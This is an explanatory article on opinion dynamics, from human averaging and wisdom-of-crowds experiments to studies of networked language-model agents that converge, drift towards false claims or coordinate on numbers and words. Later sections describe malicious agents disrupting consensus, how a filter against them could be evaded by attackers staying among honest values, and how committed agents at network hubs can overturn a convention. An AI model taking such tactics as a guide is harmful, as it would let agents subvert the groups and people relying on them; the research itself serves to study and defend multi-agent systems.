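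A common remedy is to give people with extreme opinions more influence, but that predicts higher bets in both kinds of group. Gabbay proposes that people argued mainly about who would win the game, although the bet depended on the winning margin. Among those backing the favourite, the middle and high bettors would then hold more similar views of the team's chances than the low bettor. These two would agree first and become less open to other views, and the low bettor would then join them. Gabbay's model of this process matched the data, but it needs more assumptions than averaging does.

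Unequal weights can still fit any one of these groups after the fact. If a group starts at $0, $3 and $7, every possible agreement is some weighted average of those bets. But averaging doesn't predict why the weights should favour high bettors in one kind of group and not in the other.

### Do groups become more accurate?

Golub and Jackson's condition for wise crowds concerns very large groups that average until they agree. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested small groups in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. The students answered each question five times and saw either none of the others' answers, their average, or all of them. Social influence made the answers more alike and the students more confident, but it didn't make the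 group's average more accurate.

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger online experiment with groups of 40. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average estimate became more accurate as people revised their answers. In centralised networks, where one person was connected to everyone, the average moved towards that person's estimate, so it improved only if that brought it closer to the truth.

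The two results are compatible, as a small example shows. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 60, 80, 130 and 170. Their mean is 110, and the truth lies between the two middle guesses. If everyone moves three quarters of the way to the mean, the guesses become 97.5, 102.5, 115 and 125. The mean is still 110, but the truth now lies near the bottom of the range. Someone who saw only the revised guesses would be too confident that the answer was above 100, which is the harm Lorenz and colleagues describe. The individual guesses have still improved, with their root-mean-square error falling from about 44 to about 15.

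The mean improves if the people who are most wrong also move the most. If only the person at 170 moves halfway to the mean, the new guesses are 60, 80, 130 and 140, and the mean is 102.5. Becker and colleagues found that more accurate people tended to revise their answers less, which gave them more influence on the group. In a centralised network, one person's central position can outweigh this advantage. Social influence can therefore bring a crowd's average closer to the truth while destroying the variety an observer could use to judge how uncertain the crowd is.

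### From one answer to a long debate

Most of these experiments record one or two changes of opinion, while the theory concerns what happens after many. Takács and colleagues showed some participants the same partner's opinion twice, and the second shift was far smaller than the first. If someone moves 30 per cent of the way to a partner whose opinion stays fixed, the second shift under plain averaging should be 70 per cent of the first. In the model with stubbornness, it should be only about 25 per cent, if each person's stubbornness equals the weight they give their own current opinion. The result therefore fits the stubbornness model better, although the real partners could also change their opinions.

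Chacoma and Zanette used their one-step results to simulate a population of 10,000. Almost 90 per cent of the agents eventually reached the highest level of confidence, and the group still agreed on the mean of its starting opinions, with the spread halving about every 16 meetings per agent. The simulation assumes that all agents respond with the same probabilities, and that these stay the same however many times they meet. In the experiment, about 60 per cent of answers stayed the same after people saw another individual's answer. A single round would give the same percentage whether everyone keeps their answer 60 per cent of the time or some people never change theirs. In the first case the population slowly agrees, but in the second, disagreement is permanent if the people who never change hold different opinions.

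The evidence also covers a narrow range of people and questions. Many participants were students, and many questions had a numerical answer that nobody had much reason to defend. People may hold on harder to a political or religious view, or listen more to a friend than to a stranger's number on a screen. The effect of an argument can also change unexpectedly over time. In the first Dutch study, the arguments seemed to have more effect after a week than on the same day. To find out whether repeated averaging describes a real debate, researchers would need to follow the same people on the same question over many exchanges, and know whom each had heard.

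## Do groups of language models follow the averaging rules?

Recording long debates costs less with language models, the programs behind chatbots, than with people. A researcher can give each copy of a model a starting opinion, choose the network that connects them and log every message. In experiments so far, groups of models have often reached agreement in roughly the way the averaging rules predict, but usually on a different value.

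### Right speed, wrong destination

Yazici and colleagues ran groups of 20 agents, all using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 80 rounds. They prompted each agent to start out for, neutral or against on a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work. In every round, each agent received its own last message and those of its neighbours, then wrote a new one. The prompts instructed "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.8 and "open-minded" agents 0.6, with the rest split equally among their neighbours. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored each message on a seven-point scale from against to for, and the researchers converted the scores to numbers between 0 and 1.

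In 50 runs about Bitcoin, the standard deviation of the opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, and an exponential curve fitted the fall closely. Across 315 runs on all topics, the final standard deviation was 0.083, half a step on the scoring scale. In 110 runs in which the researchers varied the networks and the self-weights, disagreement halved about as fast as the second eigenvalue predicts.

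The averaging model did much worse on the agreed value, which it predicts will be the influence-weighted average of the starting opinions. The typical error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Starting opinions were an even random mix, so the model nearly always forecast a value near the middle, but many groups ended far from it. In 150 further runs, most agents started on the same side. Groups that started against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that started in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the tendency was in the opposite direction, towards being in favour.

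The prompts may explain part of the success with speed, because they stated the weights and the test therefore partly measures how well the model follows numerical instructions. In 108 runs without stated weights, the final disagreement was twice as large, at 0.165.

### A pull that all agents share

A small change to the averaging rule can produce both results. Suppose that in every round each agent gives a weight β to a fixed opinion b, which comes from the model and not from the discussion:

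x_i(t+1) = (1 − β) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t) + βb.

The last term is the same for every agent, so it cancels when we compare two agents. Disagreement shrinks by a factor of (1 − β)|λ| a round, where λ is the second eigenvalue, while the group's distance from b shrinks by a factor of 1 − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.05, disagreement halves every 2.5 rounds, compared with every 3.1 when β is 0, a difference that would be hard to notice in noisy data. But after 80 rounds, less than 2 per cent of the group's original distance from b is left. The network then largely determines how fast the agents agree, while the model determines which opinion they settle on. Stubbornness works in a similar way, but it ties each agent to its own starting opinion and so preserves disagreement.

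*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of rule on groups of 30 agents, using models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and the topics of climate change, vaccines and gun control. Each agent read a sample of its neighbours' posts and wrote its own, and a program scored every post by its similarity to statements for and against. The researchers fitted eight rules to some of the runs and used them to predict others. Adding the shared opinion b cut the error in the predicted mean opinion by up to 88 per cent. Adding stubbornness or a preference for like-minded neighbours barely helped.

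Neighbours had surprisingly little influence in these fits, with a total weight between 0.004 and 0.17, compared with 0.17 to 0.37 for b. The network therefore also has little effect on how fast opinions converge. For Llama 3.1 on climate change, an agent's own opinion had a weight of 0.65 and its neighbours' opinions 0.02, so about 65 per cent of the disagreement would remain after each time step if everyone heard everyone, and 67 per cent if two halves of the group never heard each other. The agents in the first study, by contrast, had instructions to give their neighbours a weight of 0.2 or 0.4. The halving-time formula should work only for groups whose members give substantial weight to one another's opinions.

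Probine and colleagues warn that b may come from the wording of the prompts or the way the program scores posts, rather than from an opinion the model holds.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) is more favourable to the classical models. It found that DeepSeek V3 agents followed plain averaging almost perfectly and Qwen2.5 agents came close, while Mistral Large agents fitted worst. The prompt let agents take their initial beliefs into account in the stubbornness condition but not in the plain-averaging condition, so a good fit to either rule is evidence about the prompt as well as the model.

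### Measuring one update at a time

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured the update rule directly instead of inferring it from long discussions. The study tested eight openly available models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An agent's state was its *credence*, the probability it assigned to a claim. Of the 45 claims, 15 were true, 15 were common myths and 15 were open questions.

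In each test, a short chat history showed the model stating a percentage for the claim and another participant stating a different one, and the model had to give an updated figure. Dhayalkar calculated this figure by averaging all two-digit numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each, rather than relying on a single answer. Seven starting credences, seven peer credences, four wordings and 45 claims make 8,820 exchanges per model. In another 315 tests, each model had to reconsider without any peer message, for a total of 73,080 tests across eight models.

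The *realised weight* is the share of the distance to the peer that the agent covers:

λ = (x_i' − x_i)/(x_j − x_i),

where x_i is the agent's old credence, x_i' its new one and x_j the peer's. (This λ is not an eigenvalue.) Suppose an agent at 0.2 hears a peer at 0.8. If it moves to 0.5, the realised weight is 0.5, as in ordinary averaging. If it moves to 0.95, the weight is 1.25, and if it moves to 0.05, the weight is −0.25. In the last two cases the agent has left the convex hull of the two credences, which no averaging rule allows.

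| Model | Updates outside the hull | Outside the hull and against the model's own drift | Negative weight | Simulated groups mostly believe false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% | yes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% | yes |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 9% | 8% | no |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 13% | 22% | yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 8% | 13% | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 5% | 24% | no |
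| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 4% | 14% | no |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 9% | 5% | no |

Averaging would give zero in the first three columns. Models change their answers even when nobody else has spoken, so the second column counts only updates that left the hull in the opposite direction to this drift. This lowers the shares a great deal.

Dhayalkar describes negative weights as active repulsion, but the same correction weakens that reading. He calculated weights only for the 5,040 exchanges per model in which the credences were far enough apart. For Gemma 2, about 1,220 of these had a negative weight, which means they left the hull. But only about 430 of all 8,820 exchanges left the hull against the model's own drift. So in about 65% or more of the cases of apparent repulsion, the model moved in the direction it was already drifting.

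Two features of the method also make it easier for a credence to fall outside the hull. In a seventh of the exchanges the peer repeats the agent's own figure, so the hull is a single point and any change leaves it. Averaging over possible answers can move the credence outside the hull too. If agent and peer are both at 95 per cent, and the model gives a 90 per cent chance to "95" and a 10 per cent chance to "50", its credence is 90.5 per cent, although its most likely answer is still 95.

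### Is it wrong to leave the hull?

People who reason well also sometimes move outside the convex hull of the opinions they held before a discussion. Suppose two forecasters both start at even odds and each reaches a probability of 0.8 from independent evidence. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so if they pool it, the odds become 16 to 1 and both should move to about 0.94. This argument requires independent evidence, which copies of a model that have read the same question usually lack.

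Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, observed the effect in larger models. They arranged three copies of a model in a one-way ring and had them diagnose a disease from the same list of symptoms. For five rounds, each agent saw the previous answer and explanation of the agent before it. At least one agent's confidence in the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77 per cent of runs with Llama 3.1 70B, 23 per cent with Qwen3 32B and 27 per cent with gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama run, confidence in a correct diagnosis of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

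Despite their higher confidence, the Llama groups ended on the right disease in only 43 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent for the other two models. Pokharel and Dantu explain the climb in confidence by a hidden anchor, a separate b for each agent. For Llama, anchors fitted to some runs explained 44 per cent of the variation in agents' moves in other runs, while plain averaging explained 5 per cent. On this measure, the anchor was no better than averaging for Qwen3 and far worse for gpt-oss. The evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes from one model on ten medical cases.

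### How groups come to believe false claims

If each exchange raises the two agents' average credence by 0.1, a group that starts at 0.3 approaches certainty within about seven rounds. Dhayalkar found that this drift averaged about 0.25 per exchange on false claims for the smallest Qwen model and 0.10 for the next smallest. Both drifted about as much on true claims, so they were agreeing rather than weighing evidence. Llama, by contrast, drifted up by 0.19 on true claims and down by 0.09 on false ones.

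Dhayalkar could not feasibly run thousands of real agents, so he turned each model's measured responses into a function and used it to simulate 10,000 agents. In each of 30 rounds, every agent heard from one random neighbour. Groups based on four of the eight models ended up believing false claims. The two smallest Qwen models did so on every network, Qwen 7B in 83 per cent of runs and Gemma 3 in 88 per cent. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Qwen 3B rejected the false claims that Qwen 7B accepted. But Qwen 3B's belief tends to drift down whatever the claim, and groups of real Qwen 3B agents also ended below 0.5 on a true claim.

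Groups of 12 real agents gave similar results after eight rounds. Their final credence in false claims was 0.73 for Qwen 7B and 0.79 for Gemma 3, but 0.35 for Gemma 2 and 0.14 for Llama. The spread of credences widened in 6 to 26 per cent of rounds, depending on the model, whereas averaging on the same schedule never widened it.

The result on false beliefs comes from only two myths, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains. Across all 15 myths, the average drift of Qwen 7B and Gemma 3 was slightly downwards, so groups of these two models might well reject some of the other 13.

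Wording also changed the outcome. With the same network and starting credences, Qwen 3B groups ended at an average of 0.30 when every peer sounded certain and at 0.61 when every peer claimed to be guessing. Stubborn agents had less effect than the averaging rules would predict. When a tenth of the agents always stayed at 0.95, the final mean moved by at most 0.15. If the other agents had moved halfway to the credence of whomever they heard, they would have covered almost four fifths of the distance to 0.95 in 30 rounds.

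Putting beliefs into words can itself cause drift. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores each agent's belief as a number outside the model and uses the model only to communicate it. In tests, GPT models exaggerated beliefs in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude amplified negative ones. Groups that only averaged could compound these errors into a confident but wrong consensus, while groups with stubborn agents stayed close to the correct value.

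The arithmetic of averaging explains the difference. Suppose every message understates the sender's belief by 0.02 and agents average all the messages, including their own. Under plain averaging, this lowers the group's beliefs by 0.02 a round, or 0.4 after 20 rounds. If each agent instead gives weight a (its openness) to the average and 1 − a to its starting belief, the total drop never exceeds 0.02a/(1 − a), which is 0.02 for a = 0.5 and 0.18 for a = 0.9.

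### Does the network really not matter?

The title of Dhayalkar's paper claims more than his experiments can support. He simulated 27 networks with algebraic connectivity between 0 and about 5.5, and found that connectivity explained none of the variation in the final mean credence. He takes this as a failure of classical theory, but in that theory connectivity predicts how fast agents agree, not the value they agree on.

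Plain averaging would probably have passed the same test. In a connected network of 10,000 agents, where no agent has much influence and starting credences are unrelated to position, the agreed value is close to the starting mean regardless of connectivity. Dhayalkar measured where the groups ended, but a test of the title's claim would compare how quickly disagreement shrank on different networks, as Yazici and colleagues did.

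He has good evidence for a narrower claim, that the network has little effect on where the group ends up. In the groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. This agrees with the Gemini study, where the network also did not predict the outcome. The two studies conflict only if his claim that the network does not matter also covers how fast the group converges.

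The design limits the narrower claim too. The fitted function predicted a real agent's next credence better than averaging, which had 1.3 to 4 times the error. But the function covers only exchanges in which two agents each state a number without giving reasons, and it doesn't account for earlier rounds. The language models were also small, and each belief was simple, a single number for a single claim. An agent that reads several neighbours' arguments at once could behave differently.

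### Tests on newer models

*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) uses the most capable models in these experiments. Five agents with different roles, such as architect and cost optimiser, planned the software for an emergency medical app. Each agent represented its design preferences as six numbers between 0 and 1. The prompts included the weights and instructions to move towards agreement in every round without giving up core values. A run ended when disagreement, measured as the root-mean-square distance from the group's average plan, fell below 0.05 or when the computing budget ran out.

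The stated weights have a second eigenvalue of 0.25 on the complete network and 0.72 on the ring. The table compares the predictions with one run for each model and network. For each run, it gives the average share of disagreement that remained from one round to the next, calculated from the starting and final disagreement.

| | Complete network: rounds | Left after each round | Ring: rounds | Left after each round |
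|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the stated weights | 2 or 3 | 25% | at most 9 | at most 72% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 12 | 79% | 17 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 73% | 18 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 (budget ran out) | 76% | 13 | 80% |

All three models were slower to agree on the ring, as the theory predicts, but a denser network helped much less than predicted. The agents moved less than instructed, perhaps because their roles gave them positions to defend. Disagreement also rose twice on the complete network in the GPT run, and it often rose in trials without the instruction to compromise.

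Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, and stronger models had replaced it by December. Most of the other evidence comes from models even further behind. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, and Dhayalkar's models were far smaller than the leading models of any recent year. His method is also hard to apply to leading commercial models, because their developers often don't release the full probabilities behind an answer. These experiments therefore don't show whether current frontier models drift as much, or whether better knowledge of the facts would make their shared pull more accurate.

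### Agreeing on exactly one number

Many tasks require exact agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random whole number between 0 and 50. The agents saw each other's proposals, and the game ended when two thirds of them voted to stop or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all its agents then held the same number and that number was one of the starting ones. Averaging would rarely succeed, because the mean is seldom one of the starting numbers. But if every agent took the lowest proposal, they would all agree after one round.

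With no malicious agents, groups of Qwen3 models agreed on a valid number in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs. The model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67 per cent of its runs and the model with 8 billion in 16 per cent. The success rate fell from 47 per cent with four agents to 33 per cent with sixteen. Most failed runs reached the time limit rather than agreeing on an invalid number. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might exist lowered the larger model's success rate from 75 to 59 per cent, although there were none. When the researchers did add malicious agents, even one made agreement rare, but these agents mainly blocked agreement and seldom steered the group to a bad value.

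Classical fault-tolerant methods can repair some of this. If B agents in a complete network are malicious, some method can guarantee agreement exactly when the network has at least 3B + 1 agents. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B, so this condition allows up to seven malicious agents. The honest agents often failed to agree even when far fewer were malicious. The researchers then filtered each honest agent's inputs, removing the B highest and B lowest numbers before the model saw them. Nearly all groups then agreed, even with more than seven malicious agents.

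That last result depends on the attackers' tactics. They did not know about the filter, and they pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. An attacker that stayed among the honest values could get past it.

The filter also helped when no agents were malicious. With the six highest and six lowest numbers removed, all ten groups agreed, compared with six in ten without the filter. This left only two or three numbers in the middle, so the agents chose from values close to the median. On a dense but incomplete network, groups usually agreed without the filter as long as the number of malicious agents stayed within the theoretical limit, and adding it helped little.

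Agents that share a model can sometimes agree without discussion. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) had copies of the same model settle conflicts over which agent should take which goal. Copies of five of the seven models agreed on more than 90 per cent of conflicts in the first round, while copies of the two Llama models agreed on 71 and 61 per cent. Identical agents may agree more easily when the task gives them a reason to prefer one option, which choosing an arbitrary number between 0 and 50 does not.

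### Choosing a word

Researchers also study how groups of models settle on a convention, such as one of two words. This differs from averaging because an agent can't move halfway from one word to another. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents that met in pairs and scored when they chose the same word. Each agent's choice depended on its last five meetings, with probabilities taken from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

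Agreement took up to twelve times as long on sparse networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With the words "tall" and "short", "tall" won almost every run when any two agents could meet, but "short" won almost every run when each agent had only four contacts.

The network mattered more when some agents tried to overturn a convention by always using the other word. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median share of agents needed to do this was 3 per cent if they were at the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they had the fewest contacts.
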